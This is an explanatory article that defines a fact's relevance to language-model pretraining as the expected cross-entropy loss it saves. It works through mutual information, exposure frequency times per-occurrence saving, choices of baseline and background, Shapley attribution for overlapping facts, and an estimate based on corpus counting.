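# Measuring how much a fact matters for next-token prediction by the pretraining loss it saves

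## Why a yes-or-no test of relevance to prediction fails on broad training text

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers pretrain it by running it over a very large collection of documents, the pretraining corpus, and adjusting its parameters to improve its predictions. The network comes to store facts about the world because many predictions depend on them. A fact here is the definite answer to a question that could have had a different answer, such as where a person was born. Some facts help with a great many predictions and some with hardly any. One way to measure this difference is by how much worse the predictions would be, on average over the training text, without the fact. Such a measure is needed because the simpler approach of sorting facts into relevant and irrelevant fails on the kind of text that developers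 use.

### Prediction, loss and probes

The network reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In next-token prediction, it receives the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token that could follow. Given "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris" and a little on continuations such as "a" or "known". A 2,000-token encyclopedia article on Lyon yields about 2,000 predictions, including some of the names of rivers and mayors and many of commas. The corpus is a sample from a wider distribution of text, called the training distribution and written D.

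The penalty for a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits. If "Paris" came next and the model gave it a probability of 1/2, the penalty is 1 bit; at 1/16 it is 4 bits, and at 1 it is zero. The average penalty per token is the cross-entropy, or pretraining loss. For example, if four tokens have penalties of 1, 4, 0 and 3 bits, the loss over them is 2 bits per token. (Many papers use natural logarithms instead, and one of their units is about 1.44 bits.) The loss has a floor above zero because some of the text is random. After "the fair coin came up", no predictor can get the average penalty for "heads" or "tails" below 1 bit. An optimal predictor gives every token its true probability under D, given the tokens before it, and its loss equals this floor.

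Predictions show only a network's output, so researchers use probes to find out what information it holds inside. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a probe as a simple function, typically linear, trained on a network's internal activations to predict some property that people can interpret. For example, a researcher might record the activations while a model reads the names of a few thousand cities, fit a linear map from those activations to latitude, and test it on cities left out of the fitting. If the predicted latitudes are accurate, the activations carry information about latitude. The network may not use that information, however. Li and colleagues point out that a probe can read from one part of the activations while the later layers read only from another.

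### Pragmatic and detached representations

Probe results feed a dispute about what kind of thing a language model learns. A pragmatic representation keeps only the distinctions that help with the task the system was trained on. A detached representation keeps information about the world whether or not the task rewards it. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, draw much the same contrast between world models as mirrors of nature and world models as maps for action. Their example on the pragmatic side is a hunting tiger, which needs to know where its prey is and has no use for a simulation of the prey's particles. An earlier version of the question appears in *From task structures to world models* (2023), which grants language models "instrumental" knowledge, defined by the abilities it supports, and then asks how far this incorporates the "worldly"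 knowledge that people have. (The word "detached" has an older and different use in the study of animal minds. In *Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition* it marks representations of things absent from the animal's current situation.)

Some evidence from small, closed domains supports the pragmatic side. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that models that predict board-game moves often recover only "enough of" the board to work out the legal next moves. They tend to treat two different boards alike if the same moves are legal on both.

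A successful probe of a language model usually does not settle whether the model represents the world for its own sake or encodes only what helps it predict text. For example, Gurnee and Tegmark found linear representations of places in the activations of language models. But the positions of cities affect which words appear near each other, and Li and colleagues note that plain counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography. A purely pragmatic system would therefore also benefit from encoding latitude, so finding latitude inside the network does not distinguish the two hypotheses. Li and colleagues make a similar point about a network built to score the sentiment of a text. Its inner layers unsurprisingly carry information about sentiment, since the task all but requires it. A representation of something the task does not reward would be informative,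 but to recognise one, a researcher must first define which information prediction does not require.

### Two binary definitions

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, classify features inside a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, as useful or useless for next-token prediction. They define a feature as a linear component of the activations at one layer and one position in the text. A feature of the tokens before position t is useless if some optimal predictor of token t does not compute it, and useful otherwise. For example, the number of times the letter "e" has occurred in a paragraph so far is plausibly useless, since a perfect predictor of the next word can do without the count.

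They describe the definition as informal, but it matters that it asks only for *some* optimal predictor that leaves the feature out. Two networks can output identical probabilities while computing different things internally. If the definition required *every* optimal predictor to omit the feature, a single network that counted the letters and then ignored the count would make the count qualify as useful. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) raises a related difficulty about the hidden variables that generate data. Several solutions can fit the observations equally well, so the observations alone do not determine which variables are the true ones.

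The second definition starts from the world instead of the network. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, considers a finite set of world states, each a way that reality might be. Each state fixes a probability distribution over the next token for every context c, where a context is any finite run of tokens. Write P₁(· | c) and P₂(· | c) for the distributions in two world states. The training text separates the two states if and only if

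Pr_D { c : P₁(· | c) ≠ P₂(· | c) } > 0,

that is, if the contexts on which the next-token distributions differ have positive probability in training. To apply this to a single fact, compare two worlds that differ in that fact and in nothing else that it does not entail. Let Paris be the capital of France in one and Lyon in the other. Most contexts, such as the middle of a soup recipe, have the same continuations in both worlds. After "The capital of France is" the continuations differ, this context does occur in training text, and so the fact is relevant. Dalla Riva also proves that a model's loss can reach the floor only if its representation keeps every separated pair of states apart.

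### The village and the capital

Suppose a single municipal web page gives a village's altitude as 412 metres. If the altitude were 418 metres and the page gave that figure instead, the next-token distribution after "the village lies at an altitude of" would be different. This context has positive probability under D because it appeared in a sample from D. The condition requires only a probability above zero, so one page is enough to make the village's altitude relevant to next-token prediction in exactly the same sense as the capital of France.

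The definition from Rofin and colleagues has the same problem for a different reason. It applies to one position in one text: the altitude is useful right after "lies at an altitude of" and useless nearly everywhere else. Classifying the fact as a whole requires a rule for combining the results from single positions. If a fact counts as useful when it helps prediction at any position, almost every recorded fact is useful. If it has to help at every position, no fact is useful, since even the capital of France doesn't help in the soup recipe. Neither rule distinguishes the capital from the village's altitude.

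A yes-or-no test of relevance becomes less useful as the training text broadens. Dalla Riva shows that adding text to a training mix can separate world states that were merged before but can never merge states that were separate. If a share α of the mix is new text, the average distance between the next-token distributions of two worlds is (1 − α) times the old distance plus α times the distance under the new text. Any α strictly between zero and one therefore keeps the old separations and adds any new ones. Dalla Riva's own corpora show this on a small scale. With languages as the world states and held-out text from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto*, the number of distinguishable classes went from one to two, three and then five as the range of prediction tasks expanded. A web-scale corpus separates far more states, because it includes pages on village altitudes,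 discontinued bus routes and the results of regional chess tournaments.

The facts that the binary test classes as irrelevant are of little use for the dispute. If two worlds that differ in such a fact give the same next-token distribution in every context that occurs, they also give the same distribution over whole documents, because a document's probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. The text then contains no evidence about which world is real. A model that had only that text could not know the fact, however detached its representations were, and a probe for it should fail on either hypothesis. Any text that could teach a model the fact is also text that the model has to predict, so every fact a model could have learned is relevant on the binary test.

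One could try to rescue the test with a threshold, and count a fact as relevant only when the difference it makes exceeds some minimum. Dalla Riva does introduce a threshold of this kind in one part of the analysis. But a threshold needs a quantity to apply to, so this repair already concedes that relevance comes in degrees, and the quantity has more to tell than the verdict. An experiment in the same paper makes the loss of information visible. Small transformers trained on Lisp code, a programming language full of nested brackets, while Dalla Riva varied the share of the code that kept its brackets. The measure of success was how much more predictable the models found correctly bracketed code than code with its brackets shuffled. With no brackets in training this gap was −0.002, in effect zero. With brackets in a tenth of the code it was 0.46, and with brackets throughout it was 0.78. Bracket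 structure is relevant, on the binary test, in both of the last two conditions, and the test has no way to register that the models picked up much more of it in one than in the other. (Bracket balance is a property of code and hardly a fact about the world, and these are toy models, so the result illustrates the point without measuring anything about web text.)

### The next token and the tokens after it

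The definition from Rofin and colleagues concerns only the immediate next token, whereas pretraining loss averages over every position. Information can be useless for one prediction and decisive a few tokens later. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using a variant of Connect-4. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. Each token is a column number, and a column is a legal move as long as it has room. Two boards with different column heights allow the same next moves if no column is full on either. In the pair of boards the paper illustrates, the shortest sequence of moves that is legal on one and illegal on the other has length four. On a grid with 1,000 rows, a predictor that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 proposes a legal move in more than 99% of states, although it encodes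 nothing about the board.

The column heights are therefore almost never useful for predicting the next token, but a transformer may still learn to compute them. Rofin and colleagues identify two ways this can happen. Later positions in a transformer can read the activations at earlier ones, so errors on later tokens also shape what the network computes at earlier positions, which is known as pre-caching. The network also applies the same parameters at every position, so a computation that helps prediction at one position tends to run at others too, which they call circuit sharing.

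They tested the idea on sequences whose first half is random and whose second half consists of the tokens most frequent in the first. During the random half, knowing which token leads the count cannot improve the next prediction. Probes could nonetheless read it from the activations there, and they did worst when the researchers had blocked both routes in training. Pre-caching matters for ordinary prose as well. On simple children's stories, small models with pre-caching blocked had a loss of 3.29, against 2.53 for models trained normally. (The same framework accounts for part of what they find in a model of the game Othello.)

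A feature that does not help predict the immediate next token can therefore still lower the loss on later tokens, so finding one does not by itself show that a representation is detached. A fact is relevant in the sense needed here if it helps predict any token in the training distribution. Dalla Riva's condition already has this scope, since it covers all training contexts. But that scope also makes the village count as relevant, so the remedy must be a measure that covers all training contexts and records how much a fact matters across them.

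A measure of how much a fact matters for prediction has to rank facts, placing the capital of France far above the altitude of the village. It should also give zero to any fact that is irrelevant under Dalla Riva's condition, because when two worlds produce the same next-token distributions, knowing which one is real saves no loss. The distance in Dalla Riva's mixing argument, an average of the squared Hellinger distance, does both for pairs of worlds. However, it compares square roots of probabilities, and the result is a pure number that can't be read directly as an amount of loss. Dalla Riva therefore treats it as auxiliary and proves the main results for cross-entropy itself. The measure also needs units, and the natural choice is bits per token, which training already uses.

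## Defining the score as the expected loss a fact saves

The relevance score of a fact f, written R(f), is the expected pretraining loss of a predictor that lacks the fact minus the expected loss of a predictor that has it:

R(f) = E_D[loss without f] − E_D[loss with f].

Both averages are over the training distribution D, and the score is in bits per token. If a predictor's average loss is 2.000005 bits per token without some fact and 2.000000 with it, the fact's score is 5 × 10⁻⁶ bits per token.

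Statisticians valued information this way long before language models existed. In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) define the benefit of a piece of information as the smallest expected loss achievable without it minus the smallest achievable with it, a formula they trace to DeGroot (1962). The definition works with any loss function. To find which loss functions give sensible answers, they require only that processing the thing to be predicted must not make the information more valuable, provided the processing discards nothing the information bears on.

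Accuracy, the share of correct guesses, fails this requirement. Suppose a text continues "she goes to work by" with "car", "automobile" or "train", and the fact is whether she lives in a suburb or in the city, with both equally likely. The probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in the suburb and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 in the city. "Train" is the best single guess in both places, so a predictor is right half the time with or without the fact. If "car" and "automobile" count as one outcome, the best guess depends on where she lives, and the fact raises accuracy from 50% to 60%. Merging two synonyms has therefore raised the fact's measured benefit from zero to 10 percentage points. Under cross-entropy, the fact saves 0.029 bits in both versions. Jiao and colleagues prove that, when the predicted variable has three or more possible values, only one measure of benefit meets the requirement, up to a constant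 factor. That measure is mutual information, which is the expected saving in log loss, the penalty that cross-entropy averages. With only two possible values, other measures also meet the requirement. Token vocabularies have many thousands of entries, so the theorem supports scoring facts by the loss that pretraining already uses.

### The score of an ideal predictor

To average over what a fact might have been, we need the alternatives and their probabilities. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) treat the facts of the universe as a draw from a prior distribution, made before anyone writes any text. In their example, a person is born in 1996 in one universe and in 1999 in another. The answer to a question is then a random variable F, as are the context C and the next token Y.

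An ideal (that is, optimal) predictor that has only the context has an expected loss equal to the conditional entropy H(Y | C), the uncertainty about the next token that remains after reading C. With the fact as well, its expected loss is H(Y | C, F). The score is therefore

R(f) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F) = I(Y; F | C),

which is the conditional mutual information between the fact and the next token. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly for the facts that the binary test classes as irrelevant.

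Dalla Riva's Theorem 8 expresses the same quantity through the next-token distributions of different worlds. It takes a set of world states w with prior probabilities π(w) and an encoding that assigns each state a code. States that share a code form a cell, and a predictor that receives only the code cannot distinguish between them. The theorem gives the increase in expected loss from merging these states, and its proof has three steps.

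First, fix one cell and one context. If the true next-token distribution is P and the predictor outputs Q, its expected loss is H(P) + KL(P‖Q). The first term is the randomness of the text itself, which no choice of Q can reduce. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits paid for using Q in place of P. Second, the predictor has to output the same Q for every state in the cell. The weighted average of the extra bits is smallest when Q is the weighted average of the distributions in the cell, written P̄. Third, substitute P̄ for Q. What remains is the average of KL(P_w‖P̄) over the states in the cell, known as their weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JS. Averaging over contexts and cells gives

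best achievable loss = H(Y | C, W) + E_C [ Σₓ πₓ JSₓ(C) ],

where W is the world state, πₓ is the total prior probability of cell x, and JSₓ(C) is the divergence within that cell in context C. The second term equals I(Y; W | C, X), with X standing for the code. Dalla Riva describes the ingredients as standard information theory and claims novelty only for assembling them around world states and next tokens. In numerical checks on small artificial cases and on held-out corpora, the excess loss coincided with the Jensen–Shannon term, as it should for an exact identity.

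R(f) is the excess loss in the theorem when the encoding preserves everything about the world except f. Each cell then contains states that differ only in f, so the excess loss is the score of f for a predictor that already has every other fact.

Suppose two equally likely states affect the next token in only one context, which occurs at one in a thousand positions. In that context, the next token is "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1 in the first state, and these probabilities are reversed in the second. A predictor that cannot tell the states apart does best by giving each token probability 0.5, for an average loss of 1 bit. Telling them apart reduces the lowest possible average loss to 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or 0.469 bits. This saves 0.531 bits each time the context occurs, so the score is about 0.00053 bits per token when averaged over all positions.

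Dalla Riva's theorem assumes that the context is independent of the world state, so reading the context gives no hint about which state is the real one. Real text can break this assumption. For example, the first sentence of a biography may give the subject's birthplace, and a predictor without the fact can copy it from there when the town comes up again. The expression I(Y; F | C) covers this case because it lets that predictor's guesses depend on everything in the context. Applying the theorem with fixed prior weights would count the saving again at every mention.

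### Frequency times saving

Most contexts contribute nothing to a fact's score. Let Δ(c) be the expected loss that the fact saves in context c, and let p_f, the exposure frequency, be the share of token positions where knowing the fact changes the best prediction. Let s_f be the average of Δ(c) over those positions. The remaining positions have Δ(c) = 0, so the average over all positions is

R(f) = p_f × s_f.

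This follows directly from the definition of an average and needs no assumption about how models learn.

Gu and colleagues obtain the same product for an idealised corpus of independent facts. Each fact has its own set of contexts, such as different phrasings of a question about someone's birth year, and these contexts determine a single answer token. They define a fact's exposure frequency as the total probability of its contexts. If every fact has frequency p, their theorem implies that the loss of a learner with none of the facts exceeds that of a learner with all of them by p times the total entropy of the answers. For a single fact, s_f is therefore the entropy of its answer. For example, a birth year that is equally likely to be any of 64 years has an entropy of 6 bits.

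*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar product in its account of why larger models have lower losses. It assumes that a network learns indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, one of which might be the ability to retrieve a fact. Learning piece k lowers the average loss from b_k to a_k on the share p_k of samples where it helps, so the overall loss falls by p_k(b_k − a_k).

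For example, one fact might help predict one token in a million and save 5 bits each time, while another might help predict one token in 10¹¹ and save 10 bits each time. These numbers are invented but plausible.

| | Widely mentioned fact | Obscure fact |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure frequency p_f | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Loss saved per occurrence s_f | 5 bits | 10 bits |
| Score R(f), per token | 5 × 10⁻⁶ bits | 10⁻¹⁰ bits |
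| Occurrences in 10¹³ tokens | 10⁷ | 100 |
| Loss saved over 10¹³ tokens | 5 × 10⁷ bits | 1,000 bits |

The obscure fact saves twice as much when it comes up, yet its score is 50,000 times smaller. Frequency has the larger effect on the score because it can vary over many orders of magnitude, whereas the saving per occurrence usually cannot. Michaud and colleagues measured the losses of Pythia models, a family of open language models of different sizes, on about 10 million tokens of held-out text. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits contributed most of the average loss. A fact can therefore usually save at most about 5 to 10 bits on a hard token. The village altitude that appears on a single page would score lower than either fact in the table. If it saves 10 bits once in 10¹³ tokens, its score is 10⁻¹² bits per token.

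p_f and s_f depend more than their product on whether tiny effects are counted. Knowing where someone was born slightly changes the odds of many words in texts about that person, such as the names of schools and football clubs. Suppose the widely mentioned fact also saves a thousandth of a bit at one position in a thousand. The strict definition counts all those positions, so p_f rises about a thousandfold and s_f falls from 5 bits to 0.006, while the score rises only from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁶. Anyone who reports p_f should therefore state the smallest effect they counted. Answers that span several tokens also have to be counted consistently. If a town's name takes four tokens and knowing it saves 10 bits in total, one can count four positions with 2.5 bits each or one mention with 10 bits, but mixing the two conventions makes the score four times too high or too low.

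### What the ignorant predictor guesses instead

To define the loss without a fact, one must specify how the predictor behaves without it. In Dalla Riva's theorem, the predictor minimizes its expected loss by giving each continuation its average probability over the possible answers. Alternatively, the predictor could be given a wrong answer and treat it as correct. In the two-state example, a predictor that mistakes the first state for the second has an average loss of 3.005 bits. The distinction would then be worth 2.536 bits per occurrence, almost five times the earlier figure of 0.531. Part of that difference is extra loss caused by the wrong answer, which a predictor given no answer would avoid.

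The hedging baseline suits measuring what pretraining rewards, because cross-entropy penalises overconfidence and so pushes a model to spread its probability over the answers it can't tell apart. A baseline with a false answer suits studies of misinformation. It resembles a permutation test, which shuffles one column of the data and records how much worse a trained model performs (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020, *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*).

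A predictor that hedges still needs a prior over the possible answers, and the choice of prior can change the score several times over. If a birthplace could be any of 1,024 towns and the predictor assigns them equal probability, knowing the answer saves 10 bits. If the predictor uses the surname to assign Graz a probability of one quarter, and Graz is correct, knowing the answer saves only 2 bits. A uniform prior is easy to specify, but it counts savings that general knowledge already provides. A prior that reflects the predictor's other information is harder to obtain and usually closer to what one wants.

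The definition must also specify whether to average over the fact's possible answers or use the actual one. For example, a predictor without a list of capitals might guess each country's largest city, giving Paris a probability of 0.8 as the capital of France but Canberra only 0.05 as the capital of Australia, because Sydney is larger. If the text is certain to name the capital, knowing it saves 0.32 bits for France and 4.3 bits for Australia. Averaging over the prior scores the question "what is the capital?" rather than a particular answer. Using the actual answer shows how much knowing a particular exception saves, and is better for comparing individual facts in the real world.

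Given the actual answer, an ideal predictor's expected saving at any position is still zero or more, because it is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the saving on a single token can be negative. In the two-state example, a predictor given the first state has a loss of 3.32 bits when the token is the unlikely "no", while a predictor not given the state has a loss of 1 bit. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes pointwise usable information, the corresponding quantity for single examples, and notes that it is negative when a model does better by ignoring its input. R(f) is an average, so it should include negative savings as well as positive ones.

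### Which other facts the predictor already has

A fact's score depends on what other information the predictor has. For example, a person's date of birth determines the weekday of their birth, so an ideal predictor that already has the date saves nothing by being given the weekday. Without the date, it may save almost 3 bits whenever a text mentions the weekday. Jiao and colleagues extend their theorem to this case, showing that when both sides of the subtraction include the same background information, the benefit must be the conditional mutual information given that background, again up to a constant factor. With B for the background, the score becomes I(Y; F | C, B). *Data Checklist* (2024) gives a version for predictors with limited abilities, in which a researcher can condition out chosen attributes before measuring what the remaining input contributes.

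An empty background undervalues nearly every fact. A predictor that has the birthplace but no English can do little with it after "was born in", because it can't tell that a place name comes next. At the other extreme, a background that contains every other fact isolates what only this fact can supply, so it undervalues any fact that others can replace, such as the weekday. Dalla Riva's theorem yields this version when the encoding merges worlds that differ only in f.

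A sensible middle course is to choose the background to fit the case being studied. For the question of whether a model had a reason to store the weekday, the background would include general knowledge of language and any related facts the model has been shown to have. If the model has the date but cannot do calendar arithmetic, the background should include the date, and the predictor must be defined as unable to do that arithmetic.

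### An ideal predictor or a given model

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information, or V-information, as the amount by which a piece of information lowers the best loss achievable within a family V of allowed models. If V contains every possible predictor, this reduces to ordinary mutual information. The paper limits V to account for cases like an intercepted message in code. An ideal predictor can break the code, so the encrypted message is as informative to it about the enemy's plans as the plain text, but the message is close to useless to any realistic reader.

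Computation can increase usable information, since decrypting the message makes it useful to a reader who could not decrypt it. Similarly, the weekday is useful to a model that has the date but cannot work out the weekday from it. The measure is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require every family to let its models ignore the extra input. The score can be negative for a single trained model, which may use a fact badly and predict worse with it, even on average.

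The ideal version of the score depends only on the text, the prior and the background, so it is the same for every model studied, but nobody has an ideal predictor of web text. A score for a family of models or for one trained model can be measured. It is also closer to what training can reinforce, since gradient descent can't reinforce a saving that the network has no means of making. Covert and colleagues draw this distinction for the inputs of ordinary prediction models. Their "universal" predictive power uses the best possible model for each set of inputs, while their model-based version takes one trained model and averages its outputs over the missing inputs. The two are equal in certain cases where the trained model is optimal.

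Dalla Riva adds two terms to the floor to get a realistic predictor's best achievable loss. The first is the loss from merging worlds. The second, the decoding gap, is the extra loss from failing to turn the distinctions the predictor does keep into good predictions. A network might hold the birth date, for example, and still predict the weekday poorly. The ideal score measures how much loss a fact could save, and the decoding gap is the part of that available saving the predictor doesn't achieve.

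*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) addresses the same concern for whole datasets. It defines epiplexity as the structural information that an observer with limited computation can extract from data, as distinct from randomness the observer can't predict. Epiplexity doesn't assign values to individual facts, so it does not replace R(f). But it supports the view that a useful measure of information for machine learning has to specify how much computation the learner can do.

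### The training distribution or the corpus

R(f) averages over D, yet researchers can inspect only a corpus drawn from it. For common facts the difference hardly matters. For a fact that appears once it can be large, as Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, shows for classification problems. An example that appears once in n samples may come from a group with a frequency near 1/n, or from a far rarer group that happened to turn up. The sample alone does not reveal which. Feldman gives figures for 50,000 samples from 50,000 kinds of item, where the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. Failing to fit one example of this sort adds at least 0.47/n to the expected error. By Feldman's formula, this number is the average true frequency of an item seen exactly once, so the naive estimate of 1/n is about twice too high. If the item were the rarest of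 all, the added error would be only about 0.09/n. (These figures concern error rates and a particular distribution, so they do not carry over to bits of loss on web text. The ambiguity they expose does.)

A score over the actual corpus avoids the unknown frequencies and describes the text that the model was trained on. It suits questions about why a particular training run produced a particular model. However, it is nearly meaningless with an ideal predictor. After the first few words of almost any document, the corpus contains only one continuation, so a predictor fitted perfectly to the corpus would give that continuation a probability of 1, and no fact could lower its loss. A corpus score therefore needs a restricted family of predictors that cannot memorize the text.

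Xu and colleagues define such a score and bound how far its estimate from a finite sample can be from the value under the true distribution. For typical model families, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, but the bound is still too coarse for single facts. With losses capped at 20 bits, 10¹³ tokens treated as independent samples and 95% confidence, its sampling term is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ bits per token, roughly six times the score of the widely mentioned fact in the table (5 × 10⁻⁶). The bound is a worst case over a whole family, and measuring only the positions where the fact matters can reduce the error, but the bound shows why comparing two overall losses is a poor way to detect a single fact.

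Expressing the score in bits per token allows comparisons between corpora of different sizes. Multiplying by the number of tokens gives bits per corpus, which are easier to read when a fact is rare. Doubling a corpus with documents on unrelated subjects halves the score per token but leaves the total unchanged. The total can also be compared with the capacity needed to store the fact. This comparison matters in the bounded-capacity theory of Gu and colleagues and in Dalla Riva's result that pressure towards simplicity removes low-gain distinctions first.

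### Facts that overlap or work only together

The product p_f × s_f gives the score of one fact, but the sum of these scores may not equal the loss that many facts save together. Michaud and colleagues can add the contributions in their model because they assume that each sample depends on at most one piece of knowledge. They call such samples monogenic, after traits that depend on a single gene. Across the Pythia models, however, they found that the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once, which suggests that most tokens depend on several pieces of knowledge. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) likewise equates the usefulness of a piece of knowledge with the fall in loss once a network has learned it, but leaves open whether that usefulness depends on which other pieces are present.

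It clearly can for facts. Suppose the predictor is given that Anna and Ben are twins who share a birthplace, which is Graz or Linz with equal probability. Carl is unrelated and independently comes from one of the same two towns. The first of two documents gives Anna's birthplace, and the second reports whether Anna and Carl come from the same town. If the predictor is given none of the birthplaces, one token in each document has a loss of 1 bit.

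Anna's birthplace alone saves 1 bit, on the first document. So does Ben's, since it reveals hers. Having both saves no more than having either. Carl's birthplace alone saves nothing, because it leaves "same" and "different" equally likely. Together with Anna's or Ben's it settles the second document, and the pair saves 2 bits. All three facts together also save 2 bits. Each fact's score therefore depends on whether it is the first one the predictor receives or the last:

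| Fact | Saving if it comes first | Saving if it comes last | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's birthplace | 1 bit | 0 bits | 2/3 bit |
| Ben's birthplace | 1 bit | 0 bits | 2/3 bit |
| Carl's birthplace | 0 bits | 1 bit | 2/3 bit |
| Sum | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The first column's total is correct only because two errors cancel. The column counts the twins' shared information twice and misses the bit that requires Carl. If the corpus contained only the first document, it would add up to 2 bits when just 1 was available. Covert and colleagues explain that, for features in prediction models, removing one feature at a time makes duplicates look worthless, and testing each feature alone underrates those that complement each other.

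Scores do add up if one gives the predictor the facts in a fixed order and credits each with the further saving it brings. This is the chain rule for mutual information. The trouble is that the credit then depends on the order. Shapley averaging, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, removes this dependence by averaging over all possible orders. In the order Anna, Ben, Carl, the savings are 1, 0 and 1 bits. In the order Carl, Anna, Ben they are 2 for Anna and 0 for the others. Over the six orders each fact averages 2/3 of a bit. For n facts, with v(S) for the saving from a set S, the share of fact f is

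φ(f) = (1/n) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {f}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

where S runs over all sets of the other facts and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. With cross-entropy and an ideal predictor, Covert and colleagues show that the share is an average of conditional mutual informations, one for each possible background. In effect, the averaging replaces a single choice of background with all of them.

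The Shapley value is attractive because its shares sum to the total saving, facts that always contribute equally get equal shares, and a fact that never contributes gets nothing. It is the only rule that satisfies these conditions and two more, on how shares respond when contributions grow and when one combines several games.

However, calculating it exactly requires v(S) for every subset of the facts, which means 8 values for three facts and more than a billion for thirty. Covert and colleagues avoid this by sampling random orders. The variance of their estimate is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. Each sample still requires computing the loss of a predictor that lacks a chosen set of facts, and a web corpus contains far more than thirty facts.

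The shares are also easy to misread. Ben does not appear in either document, yet his birthplace receives as much credit as Anna's. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) notes that in trained models, too, a feature the model never uses can receive importance merely because it correlates with one that matters. The shares also depend on which facts are listed. Adding the birthplace of a third sibling from the same birth as the twins lowers Anna's share from 0.67 to 0.42 bits and raises Carl's to 0.75, though the text is unchanged. A user also cannot decide which facts to keep from the shares alone. The three original facts have equal shares, but Anna's and Carl's birthplaces together save 2 bits, while Anna's and Ben's save only 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing more generally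 that the Shapley axioms do not guarantee a good choice of subset.

Other researchers have tried to describe the overlap itself. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the information that several sources give about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. In the example, the bit that either twin's birthplace supplies is redundant, and the bit that also requires Carl's is synergistic. Ay, Polani and Virgo (2019), in *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory*, explain that the original axioms do not determine the size of each part and are incompatible with an intuitive axiom that others proposed adding. Their own method uses a generalised Shapley value to assign each combination of sources a share of the information, instead of measuring redundancy. Kroupa, Vannucci and Votroubek (2022), in *Values of Games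 for Information Decomposition*, study wider classes of rules for sharing this information, so deciding to average over orders still leaves a choice of rule.

For many uses, it is enough to score closely related facts as a group, which takes less computation. With Carl's birthplace in the background, the twins' birthplaces score 2 bits as a group, whereas leaving out either one alone gives a score of zero. The group score needs only two losses, one with the group and one without it. Dalla Riva's theorem covers this score because an encoding can merge worlds that differ in several facts as easily as worlds that differ in one.

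## Estimating the score from how often a fact appears

The method that takes the least compute to estimate a fact's score is counting how often the fact appears in the corpus. A program counts the documents that mention both the fact's subject and its answer, which gives a rough exposure frequency. Multiplying this frequency by the loss saved at each occurrence gives a rough score. Counting requires no training runs, so researchers can apply it to thousands of facts. However, it requires access to the corpus, and its errors can be large because documents often mention both the subject and the answer without stating the fact.

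### From documents to bits

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023; preprint 2022) developed the counting method in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* to study how well models answer questions about rare facts. They did not calculate a loss-based score. The procedure below uses their first two steps, turns their quality check into a correction, and adds the remaining steps.

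1. Link the entities. An entity linker is a program that finds names in a text and matches each to an entry in a database, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as one person.
2. Count the documents in which the subject and the answer both occur. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They are known as relevant documents.
3. Read a sample of them and reduce the count by the share that do not state the fact. Then raise it to allow for documents that state the fact but that the linker missed.
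4. Estimate how many bits the fact saves when its answer comes up in such a document.
5. Multiply the corrected count by this saving and divide by the number of tokens in the corpus.

In symbols, the estimate is

R(f) ≈ (n × q / r) × s / T,

where n is the number of relevant documents, q is the share of them that state the fact, r is the share of all documents stating the fact that the count catches, s is the saving per document in bits, and T is the number of tokens.

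*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses founding years as an example of facts that a model has to store because it cannot work them out. There are about 500 plausible years between 1500 and 2025, so specifying one takes about 9 bits. Suppose a museum opened in 1887, and general knowledge of museums narrows the options to 128 equally likely years. Knowing the founding year then saves 7 bits.

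Suppose the corpus has 10¹² tokens and 1,000 documents mention both the museum and the year 1887. In a sample of these documents, 33% give 1887 as the founding year, which reduces the estimate to 330. When the same search is tested on documents known to state the founding year, it finds three quarters of them, which raises the estimate to 440. The fact therefore saves 440 × 7 = 3,080 bits over the whole corpus, and its score is about 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ bits per token. Without the two corrections, and with the full 9 bits instead of 7, the estimate would have been 9 × 10⁻⁹, about three times too high.

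This calculation counts only the places where the year appears, but the predictor also has to guess at places where the year could have appeared but didn't. After "the museum opened in", the next word could be a year, a month or the name of a town. Suppose both predictors give a probability of 0.6 to some year. The predictor with the fact puts all 0.6 on 1887 and the other puts 0.6/128 on it, so the fact still saves 7 bits if 1887 follows. If a month or a town follows, the two have the same loss, so leaving those positions out of the count doesn't change the score.

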